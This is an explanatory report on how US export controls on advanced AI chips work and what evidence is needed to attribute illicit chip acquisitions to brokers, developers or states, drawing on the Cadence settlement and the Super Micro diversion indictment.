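# Attributing illicit AI compute: what evidence is needed, and what intelligence sharing and end-use checks add

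## What does it mean to attribute illicit AI compute to someone?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which foreign companies may buy the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent large numbers of them in data centres abroad. The restrictions mainly target China. Some of the chips reach restricted users anyway, though estimates of the number differ widely. Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of certainty, about who is responsible in each case: the broker who moved the chips, the AI developer that used them, or a government behind the developer.

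An illicit compute acquisition means obtaining controlled chips, or controlled remote use of them, without the authorisation the law required at the time. This definition is hard to apply in practice because the law has changed almost every year, so a purchase that was lawful one month could be a breach the next. An acquisition may also involve half a dozen companies in several countries, most of which know only their own part of the deal.

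### Chips, compute and the agency that controls them

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications at once. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia: the H100, its successor the H200, and the newer Blackwell generation. Developers use them to train models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and then to run the finished models for users. This computing power is usually called "compute". A large training run takes weeks on thousands of chips wired together to work as one machine. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because they are physical objects with serial numbers and a serious developer needs a great many of them.

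The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets the controls and writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. It issued its first controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 and widened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS gave a military reason for the measures, describing them as a limit on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The concern has some basis in procurement records. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that wants tighter controls, cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, conduct cyberattacks and design war games. Commercial rivalry matters too, but opinions on it differ.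 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States.

A few terms recur in every case. A controlled chip needs a licence from BIS for export to certain places or parties. BIS judges each application either "case by case" or under a "presumption of denial", which means it usually refuses. The end user is the party that uses the chips, rather than whoever buys, ships or houses them. Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the declared one. Country Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran; the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Entity List names foreign parties; exporting controlled goods to them requires a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

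### Four routes round the controls

Smugglers carry or ship chips into China without a licence, often through a third country and under a false description. A front company hides the real customer by buying chips in its own name, in a country where the purchase raises no alarm. Sellers also ask buyers to declare who will use the chips and where, and a buyer can give a false end-user statement by naming a data centre that will never hold the chips, or will hold them only until an inspector has left. These methods are easy to combine. For example, a front company can sign the false statement while a freight agent smuggles the chips, and evidence against one may not implicate the other.

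Remote access is different because the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. Chinese firms did this openly for years. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Rimjhim Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

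Import figures alone cannot distinguish chip smuggling from the apparently lawful sale of computing power to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced chips after the controls tightened. It suggests that smuggling explains some of the surge, as many people assume, but also questions why anyone would divert chips into China when a data centre in a neighbouring country could sell Chinese customers the computing power.

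### What was lawful, and when

Much of what American officials objected to was legal when it happened. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to fall below the October 2022 export limits, and sold it in China. It later did the same with the weaker H20. According to Nvidia's disclosures to investors, unlicensed sales ended on 23 October 2023 for the H800 and 9 April 2025 for the H20. A developer that trained a model on H800s bought in the summer of 2023 had not acquired those chips illicitly, however capable the model was.

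Controls on the H200, by contrast, have loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export it from the United States to users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. The conditions are strict: shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the recipient must screen its remote users. The rule allows lawful sales but does not show that any particular developer holds a licence. From 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer suspicious in itself, and an investigator has to check the export paperwork.

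Two more rows of the table below, on overseas subsidiaries and renting, are based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) and *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's reading of the November 2026 rule.

| What a China-headquartered developer did | Period | Position under US rules |
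|---|---|---|
| Bought H800s for use in China | To 23 October 2023 | Lawful without a licence |
| | After that date | Licence required |
| Bought H20s for use in China | To 9 April 2025 | Lawful without a licence |
| | After that date | Licence required |
| Bought H200s for use in China | To 14 January 2026 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| | From 15 January 2026 | Licence required, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
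| Bought advanced chips through a subsidiary outside China | To 16 November 2023 | No licence required merely because the parent was Chinese |
| | 17 November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence required |
| | May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Licence required according to the Bureau of Industry and Security; many in the trade were unsure |
| | From 31 May 2026 | Licence required, as BIS has confirmed |
| Rented chips in a data centre outside China | To 18 November 2026 | Widely treated as lawful; BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already covered some cases |
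| | From 19 November 2026 | Supplier or operator needs a licence above 12 million aggregate TPP |

The subsidiary rows reflect a requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries that predates the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The outgoing Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 and folded the requirement into it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes uncertainty in the trade over whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS settled the point on 31 May 2026, stating that the requirement dated from 2023 and had never stopped applying.

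Critics read the guidance as an admission that the rules had left a gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips through it, "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was only clarifying requirements in place since 2023. BIS seems to have the stronger legal case. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a summary of the May 2025 announcement, already listed the licence requirement for companies worldwide with a Chinese parent among the controls that BIS had no announced plan to change. FDD concedes that the number of chips that went to subsidiaries without a licence is unclear. This matters for attribution because, after a year of official silence, buyers and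 sellers can plausibly claim that they misread the rule. BIS also let bona fide data-centre operators keep using, until further notice, the chips they already held, so a subsidiary that still runs such chips is not committing a new offence merely by doing so.

The rules on renting are even less clear. According to WilmerHale, BIS had once advised that a company that only provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the regulations. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese firms could be a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. Then, in the text accompanying the November 2026 rule, BIS declared that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China had always covered chips in a foreign data centre where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it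 used more than half of the total compute. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive prohibition, with some justification. But the 50 per cent threshold had a precedent. Akshita Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that Nvidia had already refused to sell to customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. The legality of a 2024 rental that took up most of a data centre is best described as contested. Smaller rentals were unwelcome in Washington but lawful, unless they involved a military end use or some other breach.

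### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip speed in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. According to National Law Review, 334 of the newer B200 chips are enough, or five of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks. Analysts often make a similar conversion when they state mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents".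 The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had allowed each customer more than twice as much TPP per year without a licence.

Splitting the capacity across sites does not avoid the rule if the sites are "linked", meaning they share workloads as a single pool. The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company. It exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

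The basic test for whether a company counts as Chinese is the location of its headquarters and ultimate parent. Under the accompanying note, suppliers should also find out whether any of the data centre's customers are under the direct or indirect "ownership or control" of persons located in a restricted country. Holland & Knight think this stretches "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A Singapore start-up whose controlling founder lives in Shenzhen would be hard to classify.

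A chip seller must check its data-centre customers and obtain their records of how they screened their own clients. If a data centre refuses or cannot supply these records, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it first resolves the doubt. (In this field, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.) An operator that bought its chips lawfully still needs its own licence if it later rents them to Chinese firms above the threshold. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that data centres which already provided a "significant volume" of such compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, and that the rule does not define that phrase.

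A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Those reports may be as useful to an investigator as the licences, since they record the product, quantity and end user.

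The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, and a developer that rented 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, neither with other Chinese customers, would apparently stay below the threshold at both. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over cloud services. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of what it has done without such a law.

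### The attribution chain

An accusation against a developer or a state consists of a series of claims, called the attribution chain: a controlled item was diverted, a particular developer received or used it, the developer's staff knew, its leaders approved, and, in some accusations, a state directed all of this.

In an invented case, Harbour Components, a broker in Penang, buys 100 servers with 800 H100s in March 2025 and declares that they will stay in a data centre in Johor. In September an inspector finds empty racks in Johor, and servers with the same serial numbers turn up in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This evidence proves that the servers were diverted. It suggests that Harbour was responsible, though Harbour might have been the victim of a dishonest freight agent or customer. It does little to identify who is using the chips, because the data centre rents to forty customers.

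Suppose an invoice then shows that one of the forty, a developer called Lantern, rented all 800 for the summer. That is good evidence of use. But Lantern may have paid by the hour for "H-series" capacity and assumed it was getting H800s lawfully bought in 2023. Now suppose a leaked message shows Lantern's purchasing manager asking the data centre to keep the model number off the bill. This suggests that at least one employee knew something was wrong.

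The available evidence does not establish whether Lantern's leaders approved the smuggling. The chief executive signed a budget line of 30 million dollars for "domestic compute", but could have ordered the smuggling or known nothing about it. The city government's role is also unclear. It owns a third of the data centre and subsidises its electricity, which shows that officials wanted the data centre to succeed, but not that they told anyone to fill it with smuggled chips.

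Some rough numbers make the point clearer. Let the probability of diversion be 0.95, of Lantern's use given diversion 0.8, of staff knowledge given use 0.7, and of approval by its leaders given all of that 0.5. The probability that the whole chain holds up to the leaders is the product:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

Each step was at least as likely as not, yet the accusation against the leaders is still more likely false than true. The figures are made up, but the probabilities have to be multiplied in real cases too. Being "fairly confident" of each link therefore doesn't justify an analyst in being fairly confident of the accusation.

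Proof of a later link also doesn't prove the earlier ones. If investigators found a written order from Lantern's chief executive to buy smuggled H100s, they could show that he or she intended to get the chips but not that any arrived, since brokers cheat and shipments get seized. If Lantern's engineers mentioned H100s in a technical paper, that would be strong evidence of use but almost no evidence of diversion, because in 2025 they could have rented the same chips in Malaysia.

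Remote access changes the first link. Nothing crosses a border to reach the user, so an investigator has to show that a data centre provided compute above the threshold, after 19 November 2026, without a licence. The supplier or whoever holds the hardware must obtain that licence. Lantern could therefore have trained its model on illicit compute while the operator at fault for the missing licence was a company in Johor that never asked who owned its customer.

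## How strong must the evidence be for each kind of response?

How much evidence the US government would need to act in the Lantern case depends on which of at least five responses it chooses. BIS could ask questions or send a warning. A committee of agencies could put a company on the Entity List. The Commerce Department could impose a civil penalty, or prosecutors could seek a criminal conviction. *Penalties*, a section of export law in the U.S. Code, covers both. The president or a cabinet department could also publicly accuse the Chinese government. The evidence needed rises roughly in that order, though no statute sets a test for a public accusation.

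### Questions and warnings

BIS needs very little evidence to begin an inquiry. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Commerce power to "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to export law, and to compel testimony by subpoena. It sets no minimum level of suspicion for using these powers. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. These powers work well against a distributor with offices and bank accounts in Texas but poorly against a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

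A warning letter is almost as easy to issue. It describes an apparent violation and urges the company to comply, without a finding that the company broke the law.

Official notices can still matter a lot later, because they change what the recipient knows. BIS sends some companies an "is informed" letter, which puts them on notice that a particular export needs a licence. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) compares these letters with a list BIS published in 2022 of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of the controls. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft after that could hardly claim not to have known. BIS could in principle likewise publish the serial numbers of diverted servers, and a company that then repaired them or rented them out would also be on notice.

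### The Entity List

Adding a company to the Entity List requires more than a hunch but much less than proof. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) introduced this wording and still used it in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025). The US Supreme Court also used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in its test for when a police officer may stop someone in the street.

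The test does not require a breach of export law. The committee could list a developer that had rented all its chips lawfully, if it had good reason to think the developer was supplying the Chinese military. It could also list a company because of what the company might do in the future.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulation on a customs-information site, gives the procedure for listing and removing companies. The End-User Review Committee has members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. When four agencies vote, three can list a company, and any one of the four can then keep it listed unless the others appeal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through two further committees and finally to the president. A company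 may ask in writing to be removed, but if the committee refuses, it cannot use the ordinary export-control appeals process.

Under a related provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security can list an address that presents a high risk of diversion even when it does not know who operates there. Exports involving anyone at that address then need a licence. This is useful in chip cases because investigators often trace servers to a building without identifying who runs them.

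### Civil penalties and the meaning of "knowledge"

The U.S. Code allows a civil penalty "for each violation by that person" and does not mention intent in that part. This is strict liability, so the government must prove the act but not the state of mind behind it. An exporter commits a violation even if it sends controlled chips to China without a licence because a clerk typed the wrong product code. The maximum fine in the statute is the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so if Harbour paid $25 million for its servers, one violation could cost it $50 million. Commerce can consider culpability when it sets the amount.

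A company that contests the penalty is entitled to a hearing, where the government must prove its case by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the violation more likely than not took place.

Some offences depend on a person's state of mind, so strict liability does not apply to everyone in a chip deal. It is unlawful to buy, store, use or finance an exported item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. This offence would fit Lantern best, because Lantern used the chips but exported nothing. Lantern would be liable under this provision only if it had that knowledge, although the exporter can be liable for an honest mistake.

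"Knowledge", however, covers more than certainty. The definition in the export regulations includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted by Brent Carlson, a compliance consultant, on a blog run by NYU. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A buyer who never asks why the price is so low because he doesn't want to hear the answer may "know" in this sense. The definition doesn't specify what percentage counts as a "high probability".

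The definition concerns how probable the violation looked to the company, which is separate from how sure the government must be that the company saw it that way. In a civil case, BIS must show that the company was more likely than not aware of a high probability of a violation. Red flags that nobody at the company had seen would not meet this test, however alarming, unless staff had deliberately avoided looking.

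### Criminal conviction

Criminal penalties apply only to a person who "willfully commits, willfully attempts to commit, or willfully conspires to commit" one of the unlawful acts. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke. Prosecutors must prove willfulness and every other element of the charge beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

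The defence can test the evidence in open court. This makes secret intelligence hard to use, since prosecutors may have to choose between exposing a source and dropping the point the source supports.

An indictment requires much less evidence than a conviction. A grand jury can indict on probable cause after hearing only the prosecution, so an indictment for chip smuggling is a formal allegation based on evidence the defense has not yet challenged.

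### The Cadence settlement

On 28 July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that sells chip-design software and hardware, settled a criminal and a civil case over the same sales to China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. NUDT had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

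The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports at least 59 exports up to September 2020, while Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* reports 56. Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of over $95 million, but each agency credited part of what the company paid the other. The net total was a little over $140.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

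The civil case depended on what Cadence had "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability". Carlson lists the facts BIS relied on. CSCC's address closely matched one on the NUDT campus. Technicians installed hardware at NUDT sites, and sales staff wrote to CSCC's people at NUDT email addresses. Finance staff noticed that CSCC had no internet presence and no credit history they could find. In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance that no prohibited user was involved. NYU's contributor thinks such letters are worth little once red flags have appeared, and this one did not protect Cadence.

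Nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person compliance team knew all this. US courts allow the government to combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. Carlson notes that this works for knowledge of facts but not for intent. In a chip case, an engineer, an accountant and a buyer may each know part of what happened. Their combined knowledge can count as the company's, but a prosecutor still has to find someone who meant to break the law.

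There was direct evidence of that in Cadence's case. In May 2015 its head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee had a colleague recall an email and send a new version without the reference to the People's Liberation Army. People who believe a sale is lawful seldom hide who the customer is. The parent company pleaded guilty even though the Justice Department quoted no such message from its top executives.

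The settlement also illustrates strict liability. Three other parties on the Entity List, one in Russia and two in China, downloaded Cadence software after they had been listed. BIS treated the downloads as violations even though, according to Carlson, they resulted from gaps in the company's systems for cutting off listed customers.

The case is a limited guide. Cadence settled, so no court decided whether those facts amounted to awareness of a high probability. BIS had also rarely relied on that standard before, and Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* reports that members of Congress criticised the agency in late 2024 for not using the full definition. Cadence is an American company with every reason to cooperate, but prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had not volunteered all the relevant messages or arranged interviews with certain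 staff in China. A developer based in Beijing would probably cooperate far less.

### Accusing a state

A government does not have to meet a statutory test before publicly accusing another. The best-studied examples are accusations of hacking. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, finds that states have no clear shared understanding of how to make such accusations responsibly. International law has rules on when an act counts as a state's own, but the standard of proof is unsettled. A paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, proposes a standard that rises with the severity of the response. A state would need a preponderance of the evidence before taking countermeasures, and "clear and convincing" evidence before using force in self-defence.

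In practice, American officials claim to demand strong evidence. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, described the confidence behind a White House accusation as "100 percent", according to SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. But outsiders often can't check this. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the US government published no evidence with its October 2016 statement officially blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee.

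Such accusations usually draw on intelligence assessments, whose main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and each permitted term has a range: "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

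"High confidence" therefore does not mean "very probable". Suppose several well-placed sources in the city government that part-owns Lantern's data centre agree that half the officials wanted to order the chips and that the mayor had yet to decide. Analysts might estimate a roughly even chance of an order and have high confidence in that estimate. Their judgement would fail even the civil standard, which requires the allegation to be more likely than not.

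Confidence levels also lack a consistent meaning. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper completed in 2019, complained that the directive had never defined them. Agencies agreed on the labels high, moderate and low but used different criteria for them. The university also doubted that the likelihood and confidence scales are separate, since the same weaknesses in the evidence affect both. Its example of nonsense is a prediction, made with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another.

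Governments also act on intelligence assessments without anyone cross-examining them. The best-known failure is the 2002 estimate on Iraq. *Explaining Uncertainties*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2004 inquiry, shows that analysts listed the claim that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons under "High Confidence". The search after the invasion found no such stockpiles. The directive was written partly to prevent a repeat, but it still regulates how analysts express a judgement, and it does not apply to purely law enforcement information.

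### One file, different answers

Suppose investigators still have the matching serial numbers, Lantern's rental invoice and its purchasing manager's request to keep the model number off the bill, and have added two items to the file:

- A freight booking in Harbour's name for 100 crates of "used office servers" from Johor to the Chinese port of Tianjin.
- A report from one untested human source that a deputy mayor arranged the purchase.

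| Response | Harbour, the broker | Lantern, the developer | The city government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry or warning | Supported | Supported | A diplomatic query at most |
| Entity List | Supported | Probably supported | Weak |
| Civil penalty | Supported, if the booking is genuine | Borderline | Not supported |
| Criminal conviction | Not yet | Not supported | Not supported |
| Public accusation of the state | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not supported |

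The freight booking is the most important evidence against Harbour, which could otherwise still claim to be a victim. BIS must prove that Harbour sent the servers, even under strict liability. Once the booking establishes that, BIS need not show that anyone at Harbour understood the rules. A jury would want more evidence than the booking. The false description of the cargo suggests concealment, but the freight agent may have written it.

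Each response to Lantern requires proof of a different amount of the chain. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, the chance that Lantern used diverted chips is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which an analyst would call "likely". That seems enough for reasonable cause, and the committee could cite the invoice as a specific fact, though it would still have to explain why Lantern's work was contrary to American interests. A civil penalty for knowing use also requires that staff knew, which lowers the probability to 0.76 × 0.7 ≈ 0.53, barely above one half. If Lantern could show that its purchasing manager always hid model numbers from competitors, the case would fail. These figures are only a rough guide, because legal standards aren't really probability thresholds.

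None of these tests depends on whether Lantern's chief executive approved. Good evidence of approval would make a prosecution much stronger, but the committee could list Lantern without it, and BIS could penalise the company based on what its staff knew.

The case against the city government depends on one untested source, because the city's stake in the data centre shows only that it had a motive.

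### The cost of being wrong

These differences make sense if the harm done by a mistake differs too. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *F* the harm of acting against an innocent party, and *M* the harm of holding back when the accusation is true. Acting is the better bet when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If *F* is ten times *M*, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to what many people mean by "beyond reasonable doubt". The ratio is reversed for an inquiry, because a needless subpoena means legal fees and some weeks of work for a company, whereas a missed one may let a smuggling network run for another year and destroy its records. If the missed inquiry is ten times worse, BIS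 should start asking questions once the probability reaches about 0.09.

The right threshold for the Entity List is harder to judge. Delay is harmful because a developer keeps any model it trains on diverted chips, even if it is listed later, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But a low threshold is easiest to defend when mistakes are easy to correct, and a company listed by mistake can be removed only if every agency on the committee agrees. The present test would be easier to justify if removal needed only a majority.

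Civil penalties are based on strict liability, so they will sometimes punish a careful seller for a buyer's lies. The argument for strict liability is that sellers are better placed than BIS to check their customers, and would check less if ignorance were a complete defence. But sellers who fear a penalty they cannot avoid may turn away lawful customers in Malaysia or Singapore. Commerce can reduce the fine for a blameless company, which is a reasonable compromise if Commerce uses that power.

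A false accusation against a state can bring retaliation and makes the next accusation harder to believe. Even a true one may expose the source it relied on. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese scholars, warned that the two countries' different understandings of public attribution in cyberspace were already damaging relations. Waiting to accuse a state usually does less harm than it seems to, because the United States can list the broker and the developer in the meantime. But if a ministry is behind the purchases, it can find another broker, and the harm from waiting grows with every shipment.

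## What evidence shows that restricted chips were diverted?

To prove diversion, investigators have to show that goods went somewhere other than their declared destination. Sales paperwork usually covers only the declared destination, so investigators also need evidence from freight firms, banks, warehouses or the people involved. US prosecutors have assembled such evidence in several recent cases, the largest of which concerns servers built by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company.

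### What each kind of record can prove

A purchase order gives the product, quantity, price, date and buyer. It is not evidence of diversion by itself, because many companies buy servers in Malaysia or Thailand for ordinary reasons. But a company that orders far more servers than it has space or electricity for must be storing them, reselling them or sending them elsewhere.

A false end-user certificate proves even less until investigators can check it against other evidence, because a false promise about where servers will go looks much like an honest one. If the servers turn up in another country, the certificate is good evidence that somebody deceived the seller. The person who signed it may not be the one who lied, because distributors often repeat what their customers have told them.

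Customs and freight records describe a shipment's cargo, origin and destination. In the Houston prosecution known as Operation Gatekeeper, the shipping papers described Nvidia chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). A wrong description suggests that the sender expected an accurate one to cause trouble. But records of one shipment rarely mention a later one. A lawful shipment from California to Bangkok and an unlawful one from Bangkok to Shenzhen produce separate documents in separate countries, and the exporter in California may never see the second set.

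Wire transfers help show who a buyer was acting for. The defendant in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu, bought chips through his company Hao Global, which the local US Attorney called a shell with virtually no assets. KEDT reports that more than $50 million came from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, so it is very unlikely that Hsu was buying for himself. But the logistics company looks like another middleman, and the transfers alone do not identify who was paying it. Chinese funding also doesn't prove that the chips went to China, since a Chinese investor can pay for servers that stay in Singapore.

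A serial number ties a particular server to a particular sale. If the maker sold that server to a Thai company and an inspector finds it in a Chinese data centre, investigators no longer have to infer diversion from quantities or bank records. This is the closest thing to direct proof of diversion, but it doesn't show who moved the server, and it depends on the number being genuine. The number on the outside of a server is printed on a sticker, which can be removed.

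Relabelled goods are a sign that whoever switched the labels meant to hide something, but they are little help in finding the real servers. Messages between the people involved can also be evidence of intent, and can supply missing facts, such as the name of a customer who appears nowhere in the paperwork. However, messages about chips are often short, coded or ambiguous, and a boast to a customer may be untrue.

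### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people associated with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, was a senior vice-president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". According to CFO Dive, each faced three charges: conspiring to violate export-control law, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States.

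Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. They called it only a "U.S. manufacturer", according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the same day, the company identified itself as the manufacturer and noted that it was not a defendant.

NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the alleged route. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to a buyer in South-East Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment. Brokers working with the defendants allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to purchasers in China. The servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which required a licence for export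 to China.

Company-1 allegedly paid $2.5 billion for all the servers it bought from about 2024 onwards. The specific allegation of diversion covers at least $510 million of servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also claim that "most" of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, quotes this passage in its study *Diversion and resale* (2026). If "most" refers to value, and the defendants directed all the orders, the diverted servers were worth more than $1.25 billion. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers, which goes beyond the charges.

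Part of the prosecutors' case is that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. When Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false data-centre leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough space. The leases may turn out to be strong evidence, because an honest buyer might order too many servers by mistake but would have little reason to falsify leases.

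### The dummy servers

The defendants and their associates allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas to make auditors think the real servers were still there. According to NonPro Archive, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department visit in December 2025 by unpacking replicas, loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, sticking them back on and returning the replicas to Super Micro boxes. The Justice Department said surveillance cameras recorded the work, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

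The replica servers are probably the most damaging evidence in the case, and the footage makes them hard to explain away as a clerical error. Anyone who still had the real servers would have had no reason to build fake ones for a government inspector. But the replicas show only that the real servers were missing. Those could have been in China, or in a data centre in Indonesia whose owner wanted to avoid questions. Prosecutors still need evidence of where the servers went, such as the brokers' freight records or testimony from someone who took part.

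Liaw's role is more contested. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) cites the indictment for a message in which he wanted to speed up deliveries before 13 May. The date fits the weeks when prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China. But any sales executive might hurry orders before a rule change, and wanting to speed up deliveries does not show that he knew where the servers were going. His alleged efforts to lift the compliance holds matter more, because they suggest that he had been told of a problem. Even those efforts would have an innocent explanation if he honestly thought the compliance team was wrong.

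### The pleas and the delayed trial

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty in April 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported, and Liaw was released on a $5 million bond. Sun changed his plea on 8 October, pleading guilty to the three original conspiracy counts and one concerning obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which cites a court filing.

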